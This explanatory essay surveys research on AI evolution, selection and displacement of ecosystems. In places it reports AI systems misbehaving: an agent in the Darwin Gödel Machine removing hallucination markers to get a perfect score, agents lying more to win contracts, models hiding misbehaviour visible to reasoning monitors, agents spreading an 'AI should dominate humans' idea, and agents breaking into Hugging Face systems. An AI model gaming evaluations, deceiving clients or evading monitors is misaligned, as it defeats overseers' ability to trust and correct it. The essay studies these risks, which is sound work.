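In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred prompts for their ability to spread. A language model rewrote a pool of prompts over several generations, using scores for how well each had spread among AI agents. The researchers then gave the resulting prompt to one of six agents working on a shared programming job. That agent could only send messages, and the others counted as infected if they ended up advocating the idea in their own memory files. A love of whales spread more easily than harmful ideas. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread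 to agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, among others, but not to those running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

They also found that prompts bred to carry quite different ideas kept acquiring the same vocabulary of resonance, mirrors, echoes and consciousness. This counts against reading a family tree into Lopez's spirals, because similar language can appear without one prompt descending from another. (The later models may also have learned some of it from what users posted in 2025.)

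Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, shows how hard it is to study such copying in the open. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days, when more than a third of messages were exact duplicates of a few templates, copied without variation. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents drifted further from their stated personas the more they interacted, which suggests that they reproduce personas poorly even when they copy templates exactly. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that public posts alone can't show whether agents acted on their own initiative or on their owners' instructions, so it is also unclear who was responsible for the copying.

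### Which of these are lineages?

Malware and the routines of chain stores are the strongest candidates for literal selection, because copies inherit something that plausibly affects their survival. People still write most new variants of both. The prompts bred in *Mind Viruses* also underwent literal selection, which the researchers controlled. Models on Hugging Face literally inherit weights, but the study of their labels measured transmission, not selection. For personas in the wild, both heredity and selection remain unproven. The work on cars and Debian uses mathematics from palaeontology and ecology, and its results would hold even if neither population had ever undergone selection.

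Rana and Singh want regulators to ask about any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" The five properties on their checklist are replication, heredity, variation, selection and access to the outside world.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues that cultural evolution was involved when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because agents left techniques and goals on a shared message board and agents in later evaluations took them up. That is good evidence of heredity and access. But taking up messages from a shared board doesn't by itself make the board a lineage, and the paper doesn't compare messages to show that some spread further because of their content. The reports also don't suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves.

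Selection needs the most care for the same reason. Sales or engagement put some pressure on almost any commercial product, but this pressure produces evolution only if the differences it favours are heritable. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but mostly offer prohibitions, such as not letting a system deploy itself unsupervised or rent cloud computers. Their most useful proposal for settling the question is that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. With those records and a count of how many copies each version left, someone could calculate both terms of the Price equation for a working AI system.

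## What selection favours when people choose and machines redesign

Lineage records can show how a population has evolved so far, but forecasts also depend on whether foresight makes evolution faster and whether human choice makes its products safe. These questions are separate, because a system that redesigned itself every week might become steadily more useful or more dangerous, and slow dog breeding has produced both lapdogs and fighting dogs.

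### How foresight could speed up evolution

Animals can't pass on most of what they learn through their genes. A blue tit that has learned to open milk bottles doesn't pass on the skill in its eggs. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. It is routine in software, because anyone who copies a trained model also copies what it has learned. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) compares even a model's first training to Lamarckian inheritance, because people's common expressions appear often in the training text and so become part of the model. The model inherits from people in that case, so copying weights from one model to the next is closer to what Lamarck had in mind.

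Learning can help evolution even if offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, and Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in a 1987 simulation. Each of their 1,000 organisms had a network with 20 switches that was useful only if all 20 were in the right position, which is one arrangement in about a million. An organism with 19 correct switches did no better than one with none, so selection couldn't favour organisms that were closer to the right arrangement. Hinton and Nowlan then let genes leave some switches open for the organism to set by trial and error during its life. Organisms born with more correct switches found the right arrangement sooner and had more offspring. Over the generations, more of the correct positions became innate, although no organism passed on anything it had learned.

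Lineages can also improve faster by exchanging parts that already work, as bacteria do with genes and programmers do with code. An improvement that gives a 10% advantage takes about 96 generations to spread, so a hundred of them take about 9,600 if they spread one after another. If lineages could combine them freely, all hundred could spread at once, in the best case in little more than 96 generations. But real parts have to fit together, and a planning module from one agent may fail in another that stores its memories differently.

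Self-redesign could save even more time, because a system can reject bad ideas before building them and make several changes at once that only work together. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted in 1991 that artificial organisms would take control of their own evolution, which would then run far faster than biological evolution.

### A model of three kinds of evolution

In November 2026, two finance researchers at MIT quantified that prediction in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026). They modelled a population whose members each choose one of two actions in every generation. The environment is in one of two states, the same for everyone, and only members whose action suits the state reproduce. A lineage in which everyone chose the same action would die out the first time that action didn't suit the state. The best long-run policy is therefore to match the odds. If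 one state occurs 60% of the time, 60% of the lineage should choose the action that suits it.

A lineage that gets this share wrong grows more slowly. If the right share is *p* and the lineage's share is *f*, its loss of growth per generation is

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

In the worked example, the right share suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One member in 10,000 already has the new behaviour. The rest still follow the old one, which costs them 0.081 on this scale, or about 8% of their growth per generation. Lo and Zhao then simulated how long the population would take to get rid of most of the loss:

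| Kind of evolution | What happens to the badly adapted lineage | Generations to remove 99% of the loss | Generations to remove 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It never changes, and the better lineage replaces it | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | It closes 10% of the remaining gap per generation and passes this on | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | It tries a variant that closes up to half the gap, then learns as above | 6.2 | 9.0 |
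| Agent-directed, ten variants | It tries ten variants, keeps the best, then learns as above | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Under Darwinian evolution, most of the time passes while a rare type becomes common. If that type were ten times rarer at the start, the process would take about 28 more generations, but the other two kinds of evolution would hardly be affected. If nobody had the new behaviour at the start, selection alone would never produce it, because the model leaves out mutation.

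In this example, Lamarckian evolution approaches the optimum faster in the long run than selection alone only if learning closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. Slower learning can even delay the last stage of adaptation, because it shrinks the difference between the two lineages, and selection acts on that difference.

The model's assumptions guarantee that agent-directed evolution always beats Lamarckian evolution in the long run: every variant moves in the right direction, an outside evaluator always picks the best, and generations last equally long under each kind of evolution. Real redesigns often make things worse, and a redesign that takes a month to test allows only twelve generations a year. So the drop from 145 generations to six shows how much foresight could help under good conditions, but it isn't a forecast for AI.

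The model also covers an evaluator with the wrong target, such as one that rewards a share of 0.5 when the right share is 0.6. The agents approach 0.5 as quickly as they would have approached 0.6, and trying more variants gets them there sooner. Their scores keep improving, but about a quarter of the original loss remains. Selection would eventually correct the mistake, because the few members at 0.6 still grow faster, but they would need roughly 450 generations to become half of the population. Lo and Zhao give a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that showed when it had made up the results of using a tool.

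### Tame foxes and flattering chatbots

People can change animals' temperament quickly by choosing which ones breed. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, described the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The experimenters tested how each young fox behaved towards people, and typically let no more than about 5% of males and 20% of females breed. By the tenth generation, 18% of pups were in the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The share was 35% by the twentieth generation and eventually reached 70–80%.

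Ten generations is only five years for a line of AI models with two releases a year, so the fox experiment supports Boudry and Friederich's argument that people can breed AI to be docile. But the experimenters started with an advantage, because the foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had kept foxes for decades. The experimenters could also see the trait they wanted, and the foxes could not learn what the test was for. The result also depended on which trait they chose, since the same institute bred a second line of foxes for aggression.

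Some tame foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches, which nobody had selected for, although a few of these traits already existed on the Canadian farms. Software can show the same kind of side effect. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents do arithmetic with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

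One market fined agents for wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other paid for any answer but charged for every token of output, and output fell by about half. Accuracy dropped to 10%, even though wrong answers earned no more than right ones, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. By the end, their prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents never learned how the market paid them, so they couldn't have planned this. A buyer who checked the answers would have noticed quickly, but many buyers of AI services don't or can't check.

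GPT-4o shows what can happen when users like a trait that the developer doesn't want. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it after small trials suggested that users liked it.

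In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Users' attachment thus affected whether a model survived, which gives some support to Müller and colleagues' worry that markets can reintroduce unwanted traits. But attachment to a warm manner isn't the same as a wish for flattery, and OpenAI remained in control. It had withdrawn the earlier flattering update within days, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

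Controlled experiments give similar results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. They usually asked a simulated audience to choose between two versions, then trained the models on the versions it preferred. Harmful content became more common in about nine out of ten comparisons. One model's sales pitches won more customers, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In the other model's social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The first model's posts, however, contained less disinformation after training. So an audience's approval can favour harmful traits, but the effect was often small and sometimes went the other way.

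### Does cooperation survive selection?

Hendrycks expects selection to produce selfish agents. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested something close to this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Their agents played a game in which a donor gives up some resources and the recipient gets twice as much. After each of ten generations, the richer half survived, and new agents devised strategies after seeing advice from the survivors. According to a summary by Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those on GPT-4o, and didn't reliably rise among those on Gemini 1.5.

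In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered language models in evolutionary tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and did much worse as a result, while Google's exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that cheated. The models' initial dispositions seem to matter as much as the selection. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games without selection and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. Over four generations of OpenAI models the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A finding about how selection affects one year's models may therefore not hold for the next year's.

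Other kinds of change can also be mistaken for selection. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts by describing their abilities to a client. When agents could rewrite their own instructions after a session, they won more often and usually lied more. One model's success rate rose from 12% to 56% in a version that explicitly allowed deception. The researchers call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rivals can't displace once it is common. But each agent revised its instructions only once, and no agents died or reproduced. Before any revision, the agents lied in at least 80% of sessions, even when nobody had mentioned deception. The experiment shows agents learning to lie more effectively, but it doesn't show what selection would favour.

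Cooperation with people raises a different problem, because people's gains from a helpful AI may benefit all AI systems, including those that gave no help. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), suggests that helpfulness might survive anyway if people restore helpful copies first after a failure. This protection matters because copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable many of them at once.

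In an illustration with invented numbers, selfish copies double in a normal generation, while helpful ones grow by half. One generation in ten brings a failure, after which people restore all the helpful copies but only 5% of the selfish ones. A purely selfish lineage grows by an average factor of 1.38 per generation and a purely helpful one by 1.44, but a lineage that is about 35% helpful grows fastest, at 1.56. If people restored more than about 31% of the selfish copies, a purely selfish lineage would grow fastest.

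Lo and Zhao find the same kind of threshold in their model, and the advantage also disappears if AI systems can restore themselves. They add that selection may preserve some helpful behaviour but not enough for people to survive. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort, and when everyone shares the benefit, people who don't check gain an advantage over those who do.

### When containment selects for escape

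Boudry and his critics agree that clean-ups favour the copies best at evading them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry likewise expect any imperfect attempt to control reproduction to select most strongly for traits that help systems escape. Their main precedent is antibiotic resistance.

Suppose an infection has grown from one bacterium to a billion, and one cell division in 100 million produces a mutation that makes a cell resistant to a drug. About ten such mutations will occur before the patient takes the first pill. The drug then kills the other cells and leaves the resistant ones with plenty of food and few competitors. Ten cells need only about 27 doublings to become a billion again. The drug didn't cause the mutations, but it made them far more useful to the bacteria than any other change.

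The same arithmetic shows when containment can work. If the patient takes the drug when there are only a million bacteria, about 99 infections in 100 will contain no resistant cell. If doctors use two drugs, and resistance to each requires a separate mutation, then among infections of a billion cells, only about one in ten million will contain a cell that resists both. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. But bacteria can also acquire resistance to several drugs at once by exchanging genes. In the 1950s, Japanese doctors found dysentery bacteria that resisted four drugs, and researchers later showed that the resistance genes had been passing together from one kind of bacterium to another.

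For AI, a leaky barrier selects for escape only if some systems can already get through it and their copies inherit the ability. Lo and Zhao conclude that genuine compliance spreads only if penalties are strong enough that misbehaviour brings no advantage, but not so strong that pretence or evasion works better than complying. An imperfect test may also punish honest systems, and the harsher the punishment, the more a lineage gains from a trick that guarantees a pass. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

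Boudry expects a long arms race without an outright winner, and thinks a rogue AI would threaten humanity's existence only if it improved so fast that nobody had time to respond. In *What Does AI Want?* he adds that viruses often become less lethal. For example, the myxoma virus killed more than 99% of infected rabbits when the Australian government released it in 1950, but within a few years milder strains were more common, because a rabbit that lived longer spread more virus. Software that depended on people to run its data centres would likewise spread less if it badly harmed them.

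A reader of Boudry's essay finds another reason for hope in escaped dogs, which still have the traits breeders gave them and are far less hostile to people than wolves are. Escaped AI would also start from docile ancestors.

But an arms race can do great harm even if neither side wins. An international research group estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019. The arms races we can still observe are also mostly the ones that neither side has lost. A fungus that people helped to spread has probably wiped out about 90 amphibian species. It could do so partly because it infects many species and doesn't depend on any one of them for its own survival. So Boudry's precedents suggest that total defeat is less likely, but they are a poor guide to how much damage people would suffer during an arms race.

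### Training as a kind of evolution

A separate argument compares the training of a single AI to the evolution of humanity, and doesn't involve a population of AI systems. Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed the comparison in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Natural selection shaped people by how many descendants they left, yet people care about many other things. Very few men donate to sperm banks, though it would be an easy way to have more children. Developers likewise shape an AI by how well it scores in training, so it may end up pursuing something other than the score or what the developers meant the score to measure. If so, it might behave well in training, where its goal and the developers' goal lead to the same actions, and badly afterwards.

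Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, objected in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the two processes are too different. Evolution could change only the genome, which sets up a brain and some of its rewards. People learn most of what they know and want during their lives, and evolution couldn't correct that learning directly. The genome, at roughly 750 megabytes, also holds far too little information to specify a brain's 100 trillion or so connections.

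Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, works much more directly. After the model produces an answer, the method calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Developers can notice an unwanted habit and train against it, whereas nobody was watching human evolution. Pope also points out that people alive today learned their habits in the modern world, unlike a model that is trained in one setting and then moved to another.

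The objection makes human evolution much weaker evidence about AI. It doesn't show that training produces the goals developers want, because gradient descent corrects only the behaviour that the training examples bring out and the score measures. A model with the goal of helping users and one with the goal of winning their approval may give the same answers whenever users approve of being helped. GPT-4o's flattery came from a direct training method aimed at the wrong thing. Models' behaviour in tests is therefore better evidence for expecting misaligned goals than human evolution is.

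### Telling selection from training

A rise in deception among a company's agents could come from either term of the Price equation. Deceptive prompts might be copied more often than honest ones, or rewriting might turn honest prompts into deceptive ones. The difference matters because retraining may fix deception that training caused, but deception that was selected for is likely to return as long as it leads to more copies.

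Boudry sets a fair standard for the Darwinian explanation. Deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and their deceptiveness would have to be heritable and be the reason for their success. He also quotes Eric Drexler's remark that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and not on whole systems that face a struggle to survive. By this standard, the changes that El and Zou and Ying and colleagues observed came from training and self-revision. (El and Zou's audiences did select among messages, but the models themselves didn't compete to leave copies.)

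Pilgrim and colleagues come closest to meeting the standard, because they included a population without selection. Each round, they removed two random agents from it and replaced each with a reworded copy of a random survivor's prompt. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, which could have been chance but may mean that rewording alone tended to produce more careful prompts. Without this comparison, selection would have seemed to explain the whole rise to 94% in the market that punished mistakes. In the other market, accuracy fell to 10%, against that tendency, so selection is the only plausible cause. Family trees support this, because in eight of that market's ten runs every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection.

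The same design could test whether selection favours deception. Researchers would start with honest and deceptive agents that ran on the same model, and keep the model's weights fixed. Customers would decide which agents to copy in one population, and survivors would be chosen at random in a second. If deception spread only where customers chose, and still spread after the researchers corrected for any bias in the rewording, selection would be responsible. In a third population, customers would check every claim before paying. Deceptive agents should become less common there if deception itself had been the advantage.

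## Energy, land and growth rates: could machines take over what ecosystems use?

AI agents that outcompete one another still run on hardware, which needs electricity, metal and land. Researchers have measured plants, solar panels and factories well enough to put rough numbers on two premises of the displacement argument: that machines can use resources better than organisms, and that they expand until something limits them.

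### Leaves and solar panels

Plants store little of the sunlight that reaches them. Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, put the usual limit for crops at about 1% over a year. Crops store more while they are growing fast, reaching 3.5% for plants such as wheat and 4.3% for plants such as maize, which capture carbon dioxide by a different chemical route. *Improving crop yield potential* gives lower figures for favourable conditions, about 2% and 3% respectively. Across the world, including deserts and the open ocean, plants and algae store 0.13% of the available sunlight, according to BioNumbers' *Global net primary productivity in terms of energy units*.

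The silicon panels on sale in 2011 turned about 18% of bright sunlight into electricity, and many newer ones exceed 20%. Unlike plants, panels don't store the energy they capture, so Blankenship and colleagues made the comparison fairer by supposing that the electricity would be used to split water and make hydrogen fuel. Over a year, about 14% of the sunlight's energy would end up in the hydrogen, or 10–11% if the panels' voltage didn't match what the equipment needed. That is still about ten times the efficiency of a crop.

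Plants store little of the Sun's energy partly because they absorb mainly visible light, which carries about half of that energy, and because the two light-absorbing systems in a leaf compete for the same wavelengths. Blankenship and colleagues add that selection favoured plants that reproduced well, not fields that stored the most energy. For example, a tree can gain by intercepting light it can't use if a neighbour would otherwise have used it.

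Which would spread depends on more than efficiency, because a plant builds itself, while a panel needs an industry to build it. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares energy systems by their payback time, the time a system takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Today's panels have a payback time of about a year. An industry that ran entirely on them couldn't double in less than about eight months, even if everything else it needed took no energy.

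The fastest algae double in a couple of hours, much faster than solar panels can, but panels get much more energy from each hectare. Binder points out that algae also can't generate electricity or hold up a structure.

### How much of itself can an industry make?

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a production system can make. A data centre's closure is practically zero, because it makes none of its chips, cables or cooling equipment. The world's industry as a whole has complete closure in parts, because it makes all of them, but it can't manufacture its human workers.

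Suppose an automated factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make 95 tonnes of the parts for a copy of itself. The other 5 tonnes are chips and precision bearings from outside suppliers. While those are plentiful, the factories can multiply exponentially. But if the suppliers can deliver only 500 tonnes a year, the factories can build at most 100 more each year, however many already exist. Raising closure, the share of its own mass that a factory can make, from 95% to 98% would lift the limit to 250 a year, and only complete closure would remove it.

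Closure by weight can be misleading, because the hardest parts to make are often the lightest. For example, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looked for the robot components that would run out first if demand suddenly soared. The scarcest were precision reducers, the gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force, while cameras, batteries and wiring were no problem. The world makes about 3 million of one important type of reducer a year, and a humanoid robot needs six of them. Even if humanoids got them all, output couldn't exceed 500,000 robots a year, compared with about 16,000 in 2025. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, perhaps ten to thirty times over if demand is strong enough.

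Incomplete closure may protect ecosystems less than it seems to. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers an economy in which machines can do everything except one task in 20. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) People freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), according to *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems*. A 20-fold increase would bring that to 400 terawatts, about three times the rate at which all the world's plants and algae store energy. Binder's argument assumes that the displaced workers could learn the remaining task and that no essential part was in fixed supply.

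### From data centres to the energy of all plant growth

Data centres are the machines that AI most directly depends on. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 17% more than the year before.

To compare this with plants, we need to convert growth into power. *Primary Production of the Biosphere* estimates that plants and algae add 104.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year, after subtracting what they burn to stay alive. Each gram of carbon in plant matter holds about 39.9 kilojoules, and a year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the power is

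(104.9 × 10¹⁵ g × 39,900 J/g) / (31.6 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 1.33 × 10¹⁴ W

or 133 terawatts. That is about 2,400 times what data centres use, a gap of just over eleven doublings. At 17% a year, consumption doubles every 4.4 years, so data centres would match the plants in about fifty years.

How long the gap would take to close depends far more on the growth rate than on the figure for plants. *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* puts the energy that land plants store at 38 terawatts, while BioNumbers' *Annual global terrestrial Net Primary Productivity* implies about 71. That difference changes the result by only about one doubling time. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of about 14% a year. At that rate, the gap would take 58 years to close. If all data centres grew by 50% a year, as the ones built for AI did in 2025, it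 would take 19 years.

Machines could match the plants' energy without taking it from them. Binder estimates that panels of the kind he proposes would deliver about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth. At that rate, 133 terawatts would take about 2.2% of the land, an area roughly the size of India. Today's solar farms would need 9–18% of the land because they produce only 5 to 10 watts per square metre of ground, with gaps between the rows and often cloudier skies. Data centres that ran on uranium or natural gas would take much less land, although burning the gas would warm the climate.

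If growth continued at 17% a year, going from 2.2% of the land to all of it would take only five and a half more doublings, or 24 years. Most of the loss would therefore come near the end, after decades in which plants had seemed fairly safe.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that one year's growth rate will last for half a century. Demand could level off, and the IEA already reports shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections, as well as local opposition to new data centres. More efficient technology needn't reduce demand. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet total consumption has risen because people use AI more and give it more demanding tasks.

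### How fast could industry double?

A fully automated industry might grow much faster than data centres do now. Binder estimated its growth rate from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. He assumed that robots and computers replaced human workers, that production methods otherwise stayed as they were in 2017, and that the economy reinvested everything it made. At the fastest possible growth rate, output would double about once a year. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* notes that other estimates assuming full automation are similar, including one that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar published in 2025.

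Binder's fastest scenario uses technology that nobody has deployed on a large scale. Its solar panels resemble the plastic film that farmers spread over fields, and last one year instead of 25. He calculates that an energy industry built around them could double in ten days to a month. This estimate is much less reliable than the one based on existing factories, because it rests on paper designs he developed with an AI model's help.

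| What grows | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria | 20 minutes | Warmth and unlimited food |
| The fastest algae | A couple of hours | Good conditions |
| Fruit flies | Two or three days | A laboratory with plenty of food |
| Solar industry using short-lived panels | Ten days to a month | Hypothetical |
| Humanoid robot production | 6 months | Trend from 2022 to 2025 |
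| Fully automated industry | About a year, or nearer two without fossil fuels | Hypothetical, with 2017 methods |
| Solar power capacity | Two to three years | Growth since 2022 |
| Electricity use by data centres | 4.4 years | Growth in 2025 |
| Production of robotic arms | 8 years | Trend from 2022 to 2025 |

A short doubling time doesn't show how far a population will spread, since even bacteria soon run out of food. Denain and Rivière also warn that the growth rate for humanoid robots is measured from a tiny base, and that buyers mostly want today's models for research or marketing.

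The automated economy would start from a much larger base than data centres. If its energy use grew in step with its output, it would need fewer than three doublings to go from today's 20 terawatts to the plants' 133. At two years per doubling, that would take about five and a half years. But Binder expects the first doubling to take several years, because the world has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more.

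Commenters on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* raised other possible bottlenecks. One thought that production of advanced chips might be hard to expand, at least after the first few doublings, because chip factories are so complex and take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy would need, and that such an economy could make up for long delays by investing more in chips. Another commenter estimated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy produces.

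By Binder's own figures, expansion would also exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine, both of which his short-lived panels contain, at around 100 terawatts, a little below the energy of all plant growth. He thinks producers could get iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium. Tin would become a problem at about 1,000 terawatts. These shortages would make expansion harder and probably slow it, but none of them looks like a permanent barrier.

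The most basic objection was about demand. One commenter asked who would buy a new car every other day. Another replied that states might build weapons against one another, and that an arms race can absorb any amount of production. The first commenter accepted that such growth was possible, but not that it was the normal continuation of today's economy. That seems right. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, similarly thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

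### Heat and grey goo

Freitas's self-copying machines that consume living matter are the extreme case of rapid growth. We can check his limits with a simple energy budget. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the mass of living things on land at about 1.2 trillion tonnes. If turning living matter into machines releases 100 megajoules per kilogram, as Freitas assumed, converting all of it would release 1.2 × 10²³ joules, about as much as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface in twelve days.

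This budget helps explain why Freitas found that heat would slow machines doubling every 100 seconds after they had converted only 0.001% of living matter. By then the machines would weigh 12 million tonnes, and doubling again would release 12,000 terawatts of heat, a tenth of the sunlight reaching the ground.

Freitas's slower machines, which would take 20 months, would give off an average of about 2,300 terawatts. That is more than a hundred times as much as people use, or 4.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Satellites already track the difference between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses, currently around 1 watt per square metre, so the extra heat would be obvious. To stay below a tenth of a watt per square metre, the machines would have to spread their work over about 75 years. At that pace they would remove little more than 1% of living matter a year,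 and on Freitas's estimates regrowth might keep up.

A global signal might come too late to help, but even a small outbreak would produce heat. One tonne of machines that copied itself in an hour would give off nearly 28 megawatts, as much as a small power station generates. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports Freitas's conclusion that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Bill Joy feared that a defensive system of tiny machines might itself attack the living world.

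Drexler later argued that nobody needed such machines. In a 2004 paper, he and Phoenix described small factories with fixed machinery that would turn prepared chemicals into products, including parts for more factories. These would be simpler and more efficient than machines able to forage in the wild, and they would stop working without the prepared chemicals. In effect, Drexler and Phoenix proposed keeping closure low on purpose. This makes an accident much less likely, though it wouldn't stop someone from deliberately building a machine that could forage.

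### What people have already taken

People have displaced a great deal of nature without self-copying machines. Ecologists measure part of this by estimating how much plants would grow on land if people had never altered it, then subtracting what is left for ecosystems after farming, forestry, building and fires that people start. They call the difference the human appropriation of plant growth. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues calculated in 2013 that it had risen from 13% of that potential growth in 1910 to 25% in 2005, when it reached 14.8 billion tonnes of carbon a year. By the conversion used above, that is about 19 terawatts, roughly as much as people now use in fuels and electricity.

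Over the same period, the human population grew fourfold and economic output about 17-fold, so appropriation increased far more slowly than either. Much of the difference came from farmers getting more food from each hectare. An automated economy might also grow faster than its demand for land. But the higher farm yields depended heavily on fertiliser, machinery and fossil fuels, so some of the environmental pressure shifted from land to the climate and rivers.

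Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that everything people had made and were still using weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes, and that it was overtaking the dry weight of all living things at about that time. At the start of the 20th century, it had weighed 3% as much as living things. It had been doubling roughly every 20 years, mainly because people were using more concrete, gravel, bricks and asphalt.

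This comparison is a poor measure of displacement. Machines make up a small part of the total, and a concrete dam may flood a valley many times larger than itself. Mining a tonne of copper may also do more damage than a tonne of bricks does in a wall. The plant-growth measure is better because it records what ecosystems lose, although it leaves out pollution and the loss of particular species.

AI still accounts for very little of either total. Solar farms producing 5 watts per square metre could supply every data centre in the world from about 11,000 square kilometres, compared with the roughly 48 million square kilometres used for farming.

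### Owners, competitors and what to measure

Farming also shows that one thing can take land from another without outcompeting it. Wheat replaced wild grassland because farmers ploughed the grassland and sowed wheat. If the farmers leave, the wheat usually disappears within a few years and wild plants return. Similarly, if nobody maintains a solar farm, weeds and shrubs eventually shade the panels, and no new panels appear.

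A useful test is therefore whether machines would keep spreading in a region after people stopped ordering, repairing and supplying them. If they did, ecologists would have good evidence of competition between populations, but would still have to check that plants declined because the machines took their light, water or ground. For example, they could compare places the machines had reached with similar places they hadn't, and see whether plants recovered where somebody removed the machines. So far, no machines outside a laboratory could keep spreading without people's help.

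Displacement by owners would still matter even if it failed that test. To detect it, researchers could sort the plant growth that humans appropriate, and the land they have built on, by what each hectare is used for. One category would cover homes and food, and the other would cover data centres, robot factories, and the mines and power plants that supply them. The second category is tiny now. If it began to double every few years while the first stayed level, machines would account for a growing share of the loss, even if people had approved every project.

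Those accounts couldn't show whether the machines were still working for people, but the input-output tables could help. Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If machines were mostly building more machines, the consumed share should fall steadily. The share could also fall because people were saving for a richer future, so statisticians would have to check whether closure was rising too.

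## What engineered organisms show about displacement

Engineered organisms, unlike today's machines, can keep spreading without people's help. They vary, reproduce and inherit traits as other organisms do, so evolutionary theory clearly applies to them. That makes them the best test we have of the claim that designed things would displace natural ones. So far, most have done worse than their wild relatives.

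### Why added functions disappear

Engineers often give bacteria a genetic circuit, a set of extra genes that work together to do a job such as making a drug or detecting a pollutant. *Genetic controllers for enhancing the evolutionary longevity of synthetic gene circuits* explains that the circuit uses amino acids and protein-building machinery that the cell would otherwise use to grow. Cells with the circuit therefore divide more slowly. In a large population, mutations will eventually break the circuit in some cells, and those cells will outgrow the rest.

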